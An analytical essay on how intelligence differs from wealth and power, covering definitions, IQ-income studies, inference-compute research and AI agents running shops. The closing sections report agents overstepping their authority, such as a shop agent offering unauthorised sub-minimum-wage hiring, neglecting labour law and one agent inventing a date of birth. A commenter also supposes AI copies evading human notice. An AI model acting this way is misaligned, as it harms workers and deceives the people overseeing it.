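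Legg and Hutter offer a principled choice of weights, based only on each environment's complexity, which they measure by the length of the shortest program that describes it. But that length depends on which programming language, or "reference machine", one uses. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents scores higher, and that nobody has found a fully satisfactory way to choose one. They expect the choice among simple reference machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents that can cope with many environments. That may be true of agents that are good at nearly everything, but it is harder to believe of agents with very uneven abilities, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI systems to have.

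Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. In the example of the two starting positions, the accountant does better than the teacher whether both start poor or both start rich, so the accountant ranks higher under any positive weights on the two columns. Giving the teacher another billion dollars wouldn't change that ranking.

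## Buying thinking with money

The teacher could spend part of the billion dollars on working out what to do with the rest. Money pays for courses, research analysts and now the reasoning of AI systems, which companies sell by the token (a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). If money can buy better judgement on demand, distinguishing wealth from intelligence may seem to matter little.

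Aird and Shovelain raise this problem in a footnote, where they say that some kinds of power let an actor in effect "buy more intelligence". Their example is the Open Philanthropy Project, a foundation that can hire more analysts to help it decide which causes, projects and applicants to fund. The analysts help the foundation choose better plans, an ability that Aird and Shovelain attribute mainly to intelligence rather than power.

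This weakens the warning about giving power to well-meaning actors with bad plans. In the toy model from earlier, money that only improved such an actor's execution lowered the expected value from −0.1 to −0.12. But if the actor also hired analysts who raised its chance of picking a helpful plan from 40% to 42%, the value would be −0.096, slightly better than the original −0.1. So even mediocre analysts might be enough to offset the harm from better execution, if they know more than the actor and the actor listens to them.

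### Telling experts from impostors

In his 2020 essay *What Money Cannot Buy*, John Wentworth doubts that rich people can reliably find such analysts. His main example is Louis XV of France, one of the richest and most powerful people of his time, who died of smallpox in 1774. That year, a dairy farmer protected his wife and children from smallpox by infecting them with cowpox, a milder disease. The king could have paid the farmer any price, but healers of every kind claimed they could prevent smallpox, and he had no way to tell which was right.

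Wentworth's follow-up, *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*, makes the same point about Jeff Bezos. There is probably some way to cure cancer in five years with a billion dollars, but Bezos doesn't know what it is. Even if someone does, he can't pick that person out from the thousands who claim to know, some of them sincerely.

The smallpox example relies partly on hindsight. The farmer had tried his method only on his own family, so even a good judge of evidence would have had little reason to prefer him to the other healers. The king could have gotten better evidence by paying doctors to try several remedies on large groups and count the deaths, but he would have had to know that this was how to find out which remedy worked.

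A buyer can sometimes check a skill that he lacks. Suppose a colour-blind man owns a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him, and a dealer says she can tell them apart. He hides the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and asks her whether he did. If she is bluffing, her chance of being right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. The test works because he already knows the answer to each question. A foundation can't use it to check advice on which cause to support, because it doesn't know the right answer.

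A warranty can protect a buyer who has no such test. Suppose a consultant charges $100,000 and promises to pay the client $200,000 if the advice fails. An expert whose advice works nine times in ten expects to make $80,000 per client. An impostor whose advice works two times in ten expects to lose $60,000 and should refuse these terms. But an impostor who believes in his own methods will accept them. The warranty also doesn't help a client who never notices that the advice failed, or who dies before collecting, as a king with smallpox might.

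Payment by result can reward luck. If nine in ten courtiers would avoid smallpox for the year without treatment, a quack who charges only those who stay healthy will collect 90% of his fees even if his treatment does nothing.

A buyer who offers a prize doesn't have to choose an expert in advance, because anyone can try to win it. Prizes suit mathematical proofs because other people can check them. Bezos could offer a prize for a cancer cure, but he would need trials to confirm it, and the researchers would need someone else's money until they won. A foundation could hardly offer a prize for finding the cause that will do the most good in 200 years, because nobody alive could confirm the winner.

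Reputation is a useful guide to plumbers because their customers soon find out whether the tap still drips. It is much less useful when past customers couldn't judge the work either. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, a record of bad advice reduced an AI adviser's influence only when people learned the correct answers after each discussion.

These safeguards all work best when results come soon and have an obvious cause, so they make it easier to buy help carrying out a plan than advice about which plan to choose. A campaigner can see whether her lawyers won a case, but it may take decades to find out whether she should have brought it. Wentworth's title goes too far if it refers to all expertise, but his argument is strongest for advice about what to aim at, which is the purchase that would most weaken the distinction between wealth and intelligence.

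### Studying, taking advice and hiring help

It also matters what buyers do with the judgement they pay for. Suppose the campaigner against nuclear power inherits a million dollars.

She could spend her money on a degree in energy policy. If she learns that closing reactors does more harm than good, she will probably change her plan, so by the plan-choice test she has become more intelligent. She has exchanged money for intelligence, but that doesn't make money a form of intelligence. The exchange is slow because she has to do the studying herself. She keeps what she has learned even if she later goes bankrupt.

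Instead, she could hire an analyst and do whatever he recommends. Her plan might then improve without her understanding why. Whether this counts as a gain in intelligence depends on who the actor is. If the actor is her organisation and the analyst is on its staff, the organisation has become more intelligent, like the foundation in Aird and Shovelain's example. If the actor is the campaigner herself, she has gained a few true beliefs, and a source of more for as long as she pays him. Barack and Jaegle, who count other people and tools as part of what makes someone intelligent, might see little difference between the two descriptions. In either case, the advice improves her plans only if she follows it.

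She could also hire lawyers, pollsters and press officers to get the reactors closed sooner. They may be much cleverer than she is, but nobody asks them whether the reactors should close. Their work makes her plan more likely to succeed but doesn't change which plan she chose, so by the test she has gained power, not intelligence. This fits Aird and Shovelain's definition, which limits power to non-intellectual means, because the intellectual skill belongs to the people she hires. The campaigner's own means is money, just as it would be if she paid for buses to take people to a protest.

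The line between advice and help depends on how broadly one defines the plan. Her lawyers choose which court to file in, and a pollster may persuade her to start with a different reactor. Aird and Shovelain say that intelligence improves detailed plans like these too. One could say that the people running the campaign have become more intelligent about how to close reactors without becoming wiser about whether to close them. To apply the test, we have to specify which decision we mean. If we are asking whether her inheritance will do good or harm, the decision that matters is whether to close the reactors at all.

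### Reasoning by the token

Researchers can measure how extra spending on reasoning affects an AI model's performance by giving it the same task with different budgets. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) did this with six models from OpenAI and Anthropic in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. The table shows the average gain when they raised the token limit above its usual level.

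| Test | Usual limit | New limit | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Since companies charge by the token, these figures show roughly how much a bigger budget helps, which is a lot on some tasks and almost nothing on others. The gains on the first two tests varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports a similar pattern for AI agents, systems that work through long tasks on their own. The agents kept improving as they used more tokens, from 100,000 to 100 million, but beyond a certain point each tenfold increase helped less than the one before.

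A version of Wentworth's problem arises here. The models could submit many answers to each question, and on most of the tests McFadyen and colleagues counted a question as solved if any answer was right. A customer would have to know which one to use. In runs where the models got no feedback, success rates fell on most of the tests when the researchers counted only a model's first or last answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when the models were told whether each answer was correct, but only 8.3 when they weren't. The customer may be able to buy some of the checking too, because in a small pilot a language model that chose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some tests.

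In all these tests, someone else has set the task, so the extra tokens give the customer power to get it done. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether AI agents also change their plans as they work. The agents had ten hours to train a small language model to do well on a test. The paper distinguished changes of strategy, such as using a different training method, from changes in execution, such as fixing bugs or adjusting settings. Across 1,338 attempts, the agents changed strategy in only 74 (2.1%) of the 3,557 steps from one training run to the next.

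In further experiments, Lim and colleagues gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 a journal, a library of techniques and a second AI system to advise it. The agent used about two to nine times as many tokens as before and did much better on the easier tests. On a hard mathematics test, however, it used some 14 million extra tokens and solved one more problem, which could have been chance. It adopted all 22 of its adviser's suggestions about execution and none of the 21 about strategy.

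When the researchers told the agent partway through a run to switch strategy, that single instruction raised its final score by up to 17 points compared with letting it carry on. When they asked it to reconsider without naming an alternative, it kept its strategy every time. The researchers chose the new strategies themselves and tried the switch in one run per test, so the result shows only that a better plan was available. Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026, and later models may change strategy more readily. But the experiments show that a buyer can pay for much more reasoning and get the same plan, better executed.

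### When everyone can buy the best adviser

In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024), Rudolf Laine, who writes as L Rudolf L, expects money to buy talent much more effectively if AI can do nearly all the work that people are now paid for. Today, he says, talent is rare and hard to judge, and talented people often won't work for whoever pays most. The rocket company Blue Origin started two years before SpaceX and had much more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX far surpassed it. A century earlier, the Wright brothers used the resources of a bicycle shop to beat Samuel Langley's well-funded attempt to build an aeroplane.

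Laine argues that AI removes these obstacles mainly because people can copy it. A brilliant human researcher can work for only one laboratory, but anyone who can afford the computers could run a copy of a brilliant AI researcher. The AI would also cost less and work on whatever the buyer wanted, within the limits of its safety training.

This is a good reply to part of Wentworth's argument. Once someone finds an AI system that works, other buyers needn't repeat the search, and one copy's track record is evidence about all the others. But Laine accepts that AI systems may become harder to judge as they improve, and where nobody can check the answers, every buyer may end up with the same mistake. His historical examples are also selective. To find out how badly money buys talent today, we would have to count the contests that the richer side won, as Arreguín-Toft did with wars.

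Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect investing talent to stop mattering once AI systems make the investment decisions, because people with equal budgets for advice will get equally good advice. Larger budgets would still buy better advice. They cite the economist Thomas Piketty, who found that larger American university endowments earned higher returns between 1980 and 2010 and attributed this partly to their hiring better managers. Suppose advice that costs $1 million a year adds one percentage point to an investor's annual return. Someone with $10 billion gains $100 million a year from it, while someone with $50 million gains $500,000, which is less than the advice costs. Trammell and Patel think a firm with private knowledge might at first get better results than others from the same budget, but they expect this advantage to fade.

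If they are right, wealth will be an excellent guide to how well people invest, but it still won't be intelligence. Two heirs with equal fortunes and identical AI advisers would make very different plans if one asked which causes deserved support and the other asked only how to close reactors faster.

Both forecasts depend on the owners of capital staying in charge of it. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Trammell and Patel take this for granted. He says they assume that humans, not AI systems, will hold most of the capital, that the law will protect property on any scale, and that people will make sensible decisions even though AI systems far outmatch them. He thinks that if AI systems can own property, they will end up with nearly all of it because they will be the best investors.

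Even human rivals can overtake the owners of capital when the form of capital changes. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* gives the example of the landed aristocrats who owned most of the capital and controlled politics before the Industrial Revolution. Factories then brought much higher returns than land, so within one or two centuries the aristocrats lost their dominance to industrialists who had started with far less.

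Trammell and Patel could reply that a good AI adviser would have told the aristocrats to sell their land in time. That may be so, but they would have needed a reason to trust it. *Keeping capital is the challenge* argues that capital will hold its value after such a transition only if reliable information remains available. An owner who can't follow an adviser's reasoning or tell whose interests the adviser serves is not much better off than Louis XV was among the healers.

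### A computer for a chimpanzee

People need some judgement to buy judgement, as they do to use almost any other resource. Boudon and Bourricaud (1989), in *A critical dictionary of sociology*, observe that a chimpanzee given a computer gains no power over the giver or over other chimpanzees. They hold that power requires resources and the ability to use them. Using them requires a plan and at least a little information about the conditions and consequences of carrying it out.

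Aird and Shovelain's definition gives the same result, since computing doesn't help the chimpanzee carry out any of its plans. An actor with no relevant knowledge therefore gets no power from a resource, however valuable it is to others. Knowledge and resources are still different things, just as a field's length and width are different measurements even though the field has no area if either is zero.

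Money takes less know-how to use than most resources, because its owner can pay other people for the skills she lacks. Someone who can't program can hire a programmer, or ask an AI system to write the program. She still has to realise that a computer could help with her problem, and to notice if the program doesn't work.

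## How far intelligence, wealth and political power go together

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that the most intelligent people don't end up with most of the money and the highest offices, though one might expect them to if it takes some intelligence to use a resource. He had told someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across many domains, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. The other person asked whether Donald Trump was then the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel adds that this definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

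### Stalin and the physicists

Patel concludes that he had really defined power. He also considers a narrower definition of intelligence, as skill with abstract concepts, and observes that the most powerful people don't have the most of that either. For example, physicists don't run the world. He suspects that extreme power is more closely related to height than to this kind of intelligence.

Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the government he leads as legitimate. Patel blames games like Go and Diplomacy, which reward strategic reasoning by design, for the idea that a brilliant schemer could outwit everyone. He accepts that an AI system could have a politician's drives and skills, but doubts that training AI on tasks like coding does much to produce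 them.

At noon on inauguration day, the outgoing president loses command of the armed forces but knows as much and reasons as well as before. This example shows the difference between power and intelligence more clearly than a comparison between Stalin and a physicist, because those two differ in both mind and position.

The Stalin example is also a weaker objection to Legg and Hutter's formula than to their informal wording. A dictator's office doesn't count in the formula, just as the schoolteacher's billion dollars didn't. The formula measures how well Stalin would have done from other positions. He was a cobbler's son who came to rule the Soviet Union, which suggests that he had considerable ability of some kind, but one career can't show how much of his rise was luck.

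Some readers replied to Patel that intelligence could contribute a lot to power even if the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent. Charisma, desire for power and tolerance of risk matter too, but someone with an IQ of 70 would have little chance of becoming president.

Simple arithmetic supports this reply. Suppose that intelligence and power both follow a bell curve and that the correlation between them is r, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. People who are z standard deviations above average in power will then be, on average,

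r × z

standard deviations above average in intelligence. About one person in 740 is at least three standard deviations above average in power. Even if r were as high as 0.5, people at that level would average only 1.5 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, which is an IQ of about 122. Roughly 7% of the population would score higher. So we should expect rulers to be clever without being the cleverest people around, even if intelligence helps a great deal.

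Another reply, from a commenter on a repost of Patel's essay, is that human power depends on complicated social processes because people have to combine different abilities, such as one person's understanding of physics and another's skill at winning followers. A single AI system could have both abilities and run as thousands of nearly identical copies that pursue the same goals. The commenter thinks humans might be unable to stop such a group, or even to notice what it was doing.

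Patel partly agrees, because he expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else by ordinary commercial means. The remaining disagreement is about how much a group of copies would need from outsiders. Copies could replace a firm's employees, but they would still need the cooperation of banks, courts and customers, unless they could get what they wanted by force or deception.

### Test scores, earnings and office

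*Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (Strenze, 2007) combined longitudinal studies that tested people's intelligence and then recorded how far they got in education and work and how much they earned. The data on education alone covered 84,828 people in 59 samples. The table gives the average correlations, which Strenze (2015) listed beside those for other kinds of success. The last column shows how often the higher scorer of two randomly chosen people would also be the more successful, if intelligence and success both followed bell curves. The formula is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation.

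| Kind of success | Correlation with intelligence | Higher scorer is more successful |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.56 | 69% |
| Occupation | 0.43 | 64% |
| Income | 0.20 | 56% |

Intelligence test scores predict how long people stay in education much better than they predict earnings. Strenze calls intelligence a powerful predictor of success, but not overwhelmingly better than parents' social position or school grades.

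Jay Zagorsky (2007) followed 7,403 Americans over 25 years and found a somewhat higher correlation, 0.30, between test scores and later income. But after adjusting for other characteristics, he found no clear relationship between test scores and wealth. Wealth depends on how much people spend and inherit as well as how much they earn.

Patel's remark about height is reasonable for small groups. In two 2004 meta-analyses led by the psychologist Timothy Judge, emerging as a leader had a correlation of about 0.25 with intelligence and 0.24 with height. However, emerging as the leader of a work team is very different from ruling a country.

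Some of the best data on the very successful come from Sweden, which tested almost all young men for military service. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) linked the test results of 59,000 men to their later wages. Average ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, an IQ of roughly 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in wages.

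Keuschnigg and his co-authors had expected something like this because they think family background and cumulative advantage, in which early success brings more success, matter most at the top. Another possible explanation is that many of the most able men chose work that pays less, such as academic research. Ability levelled off less sharply for occupational prestige, which fits this explanation. The study covers only men's wages, so it leaves out people who became rich by owning companies.

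Intelligence may still help high earners despite the plateau. The study measures how able people are at each wage, not how much more a given man would earn if he were more able. If luck separates the top 1% from the next few per cent, the two groups could have similar average ability even though everyone in both benefits from being clever.

Political office shows a similar pattern. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) covers all of Sweden's municipal politicians and national legislators. For the men, it uses military test scores and the leadership ratings that military psychologists gave them after interviews. On both measures, politicians scored well above the population they represented. They also scored higher than their own siblings, so family background can't fully explain the difference. Yet their parents had much the same range of incomes and occupations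 as the rest of the population.

This counts against the stronger reading of Patel's essay, in which intelligence has little to do with political power. But the politicians also stood out for leadership ability, which fits his view that getting people to cooperate matters too. Parties and voters choose Sweden's leaders, so the result may not hold in countries where people gain power through inheritance or an army.

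None of these studies shows whether money makes people more intelligent. Lotteries can help answer that question, because chance decides who gets the money. *Wealth, Health, and Child Development* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2016) compared Swedish players who had the same chance of winning but won different amounts. The effects on their children's school performance and cognitive and other skills were close to zero, with narrow margins of error. The researchers did not retest the winners, so the study provides no direct evidence of how the schoolteacher's mind would change.

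The evidence is mixed on whether people who are short of money think better when they have more of it. In *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function*, Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues (2013) tested 464 sugarcane farmers in India before and after harvest, and the farmers did better afterwards, when they had money. But in *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*, Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016) tested low-income Americans before and after payday and found no such difference. Relief from money worries might free some attention without raising the underlying ability. Neither study gives a reason to expect that more money would do much for the intelligence of people who are already very rich.

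### What a correlation can show about a definition

If intelligence were simply the ability to get rich or win office, a perfect test of it would predict who does so, apart from the effects of luck. The low correlation between test scores and income shows that intelligence tests measure something else, but it does not show that the broad definition is wrong. Someone who accepts that definition could say that the tests capture only part of intelligence.

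Income is also a poor measure of how well people achieve their goals. A mathematician who turns down a job at a bank may get the life she wants. Treating her low salary as a lack of power would be a form of the exercise fallacy, because she could have earned more. Studies of income therefore probably understate how much intelligence helps people carry out their plans.

A high correlation between intelligence and wealth would not make them the same thing. Tall people nearly always have long arms, but height and arm length are still different. Even if intelligence and wealth always went together, one could still ask what would happen if someone gained one without the other. Aird and Shovelain's argument about whom to strengthen depends on that question, because their advice concerns deliberate changes to one factor at a time. Correlations matter more for guessing an actor's intelligence from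 its wealth, and the Swedish data suggest that this is a bad way to distinguish among the rich.

### Able people and able nations

Patel thinks intelligence affects the power of groups much more than the power of individuals. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build a global empire. Patel relies here on the economist Garett Jones, who argues that a person's IQ is only modestly related to their income while a nation's average IQ is strongly related to its prosperity.

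In *National IQ and National Productivity* (2011), Jones compares how IQ relates to wages among individuals and among countries. A person who scores two standard deviations (30 IQ points) higher than another earns about 30% more. When two countries' average scores differ by the same amount, wages are about 700% higher in the higher-scoring country. Jones suggests that people benefit from the intelligence of those around them. More intelligent groups tend to save and cooperate more, and their voters are more likely to support policies that help markets. Such groups can also use fragile production methods, in which one worker's mistake ruins the whole product.

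The weakest part of this argument is the data on national IQ. The best-known collection, Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen's 2002 book *IQ and the Wealth of Nations*, covered 185 countries. They had test results for only 81 and estimated the rest from neighbouring or similar countries. Some results came from small or unsuitable samples. Their figure for Equatorial Guinea, for instance, came from children in Spain who had developmental disabilities.

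Lynn and Vanhanen put the average IQ for sub-Saharan Africa at about 70 or below. Wicherts, Dolan and van der Maas (2010) systematically reviewed the same literature and estimated about 82 by British norms. They also doubted that the tests measured the same thing in Africa as in Western countries. The demographer Rebecca Sear argued in 2022 that national IQ datasets are too inaccurate and biased to support any comparison of countries' cognitive ability.

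Even if the test scores were accurate, the direction of the effect would be unclear. Wealthy countries can afford better schools, nutrition and health care, all of which may raise scores. Institutions such as reliable courts could also raise both income and scores. Much of the 700% figure would then reflect these other causes rather than the effect of Trevithick's intelligence on his neighbours.

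Correlations between group averages can also mislead about individuals. In a 1950 paper, the sociologist W. S. Robinson compared American states and found that those with more immigrants had lower rates of illiteracy, with a correlation of −0.53. Among individuals, the correlation was slightly positive, at 0.12. Immigrants were more often illiterate, but they tended to settle in states where literacy was high. Jones's two figures could differ for a similar reason, with able people and good institutions ending up in the same countries.

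Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann use international school tests in mathematics and science instead of national IQ. In *Do better schools lead to more growth?* (2012), they found that countries scoring one standard deviation higher grew about two percentage points faster per year between 1960 and 2000. Their data are better than the national IQ data, and they support a milder version of Patel's claim, that a population's skills matter a lot to its economy. These skills include what schools teach, so they fit Aird and Shovelain's definition of intelligence better than the narrow kind that Patel attributes to physicists.

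A country's power over others depends on more than its prosperity. Britain's empire also depended on its navy and on the weakness of its rivals, and Arreguín-Toft found that the materially stronger side sometimes loses wars.

### Tools and brains

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the distinction to humanity as a whole in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They object to diagrams that place mice, chimpanzees, humans and future AI systems along one line of increasing intelligence. They say nobody has a good definition of intelligence that works across species, let alone a scale for it. They argue that what matters about AI is power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment".

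People today are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, but they can change the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to better knowledge, tools and technology. They say modern humans are, in a sense, already superintelligent compared with humans who had no technology. AI is another tool that adds to human power, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI.

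Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that it is better to stop AI systems' capability from turning into power. Companies can give a system access only to the data and accounts that a task requires, monitor what it does and install automatic cut-offs. The usual worry is that greater capability will bring AI systems more power and that humans will then lose control. People who hold this view tend to doubt that anyone can stop a very capable system from gaining power, so they try instead to make sure that it would use its power well.

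Their definition of power differs from most of those in earlier sections because it doesn't mention goals. A careless camper who burns down a forest has greatly modified the environment without achieving anything he wanted. Their list of what made humans powerful begins with knowledge and understanding, which Aird and Shovelain count as intelligence. So the history of technology shows that humans became powerful without better brains, but not that they did so without greater intelligence in this broader sense.

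Scott Alexander replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), and other critics have followed. One objection is that people needed intelligence to invent tools. Chimpanzees live among the same stones and metals as humans but never invented steam engines. Critics also object that treating "humans using AI" as a single actor makes it impossible for AI to overtake humans, because every improvement in AI then counts as an improvement in the human team.

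Chess illustrates the second complaint. For some years, a strong player with a computer could beat a computer alone, but by the 2010s the human no longer improved the computer's play. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this and attribute it to the human brain's limited speed, but they think few real-world tasks are like chess. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

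According to the Forecasting Research Institute, language models had passed the median member of the public at forecasting by mid-2026. On the institute's trend line, they would match the best human forecasters by about mid-2027. To refute the prediction, they would have to clearly surpass those forecasters. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) found that the model usually beat human opponents in online debates when it had some personal details about the people it was trying to persuade. But people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate, so the experiment doesn't test a prediction about self-interest.

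Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation for chess looks too narrow. AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had worked on for years, so the mathematicians were not short of time. The critics are right that intelligence can be a source of new power, as it was for the inventors of the steam engine. But Narayanan and Kapoor's practical advice still holds, because a bank can refuse an account to a very intelligent applicant. How long such barriers would last depends partly on whether the applicant can find a way around them.

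Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they expect AI's effects to be limited more by how quickly people and organisations change than by what AI can do. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless someone finds a faster way to test drugs.

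Kapoor and colleagues want to reform institutions and make society more resilient, with the alignment of AI systems as only one of several defences. They reject both the belief that superintelligence will sweep obstacles aside and the wish to preserve existing institutions as they are. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers written by AI agents. The researchers plan to repeat the tests with newer models.

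### AI agents with a bank account

Running a business is an open-ended task that requires money, judgement and other people's cooperation. Since 2025, the AI company Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs have tested how well AI agents do this when they have the money.

Claudius, a version of Anthropic's Claude model, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop lost money at first, partly because staff talked Claudius into selling metal cubes far below cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which the company used newer models and gave Claudius a customer database, a web browser and a better record of what its stock had cost. Weeks with a loss became rare.

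Anthropic changed the model and its tools together, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from greater intelligence and how much from better means. One of the most effective changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before it answered a customer. An AI "chief executive" helped less. It cut discounts by about 80%, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The executive ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. This weakens the argument that many copies of one AI would be powerful, since copies that work together easily may also make the same mistakes.

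Claudius was also confused about its own authority. After a report of shoplifting, it tried to hire a staff member as a security guard, though it had no permission to employ anyone. The $10 an hour it offered was below California's minimum wage. Another employee persuaded it that a man called Mihir had won an election to be chief executive. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that when *Wall Street Journal* journalists tested a similar set-up with $1,000, the agent bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

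Models do far better in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs an imaginary vending machine business for a year, starting with $500. Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with just over $8,000 on average, and by September GPT-6 Astra had reached about $15,500. *CEO-Bench* (2026) gives an agent an imaginary software company, a million dollars and 500 days. Both score an agent by its final bank balance. Every agent starts with the same amount, so the balance is a better measure of ability than it is in real life, where it is a poor one because people start with different fortunes.

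Real shops have been harder for AI agents to run. In April 2026, Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna could hire staff, order stock and set prices. After five months, a little over $60,000 was left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The shop had taken in about $20,000, roughly what the AI model had cost to run. Luna was asking $48 for a book that normally sells for $25.

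Luna had power over its employees but used it erratically. It overlooked 27 late arrivals, and Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna was neglecting labour law. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna dismissed someone who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of the attendance policy it had written. Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, was pleased with how kindly Luna treated its staff, and told reporters that more ruthless models had made more money in tests. An agent's profits therefore also depend on what it is willing to do.

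A café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm shows that a manager can successfully carry out a bad plan. According to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), its AI manager stopped ordering fresh food after noticing in the summer that unsold pastries were going to waste. This ended the waste, but in November hungry customers were still walking out, and the café had yet to make a profit.

The most recent test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, began on 30 November 2026. Three leading models each thought up and ran five real online businesses, and all 15 lost money. Under the rules described in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a browser and email, and could create further agents to help. It had to deliver within 24 hours and could not approach strangers by email or phone.

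| Model | Average loss per business | Total sales |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $89 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $203 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $256 | 1 |

Astra came first by spending very little, and an agent that did nothing would have beaten it, so the ranking is a poor guide to which model could build a business. Fable found buyers for building permit reports and same-day funeral programmes, and 1.7% of clicks on its advertisements led to sales, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. The trial also lasted only three days, and few human founders would make a profit that quickly.

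The agents had equal money and the same tools, so the differences between them came mostly from how they chose to act, and partly from luck. They all lacked legal and social standing. Websites asked for a date of birth, which no AI agent has. Fable refused to invent one, while Neon twice made one up. Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf and asked for human help 21 times. This fits Patel's view that power depends on authority and trust, though the ban on approaching strangers also kept the agents from earning much trust on their own.
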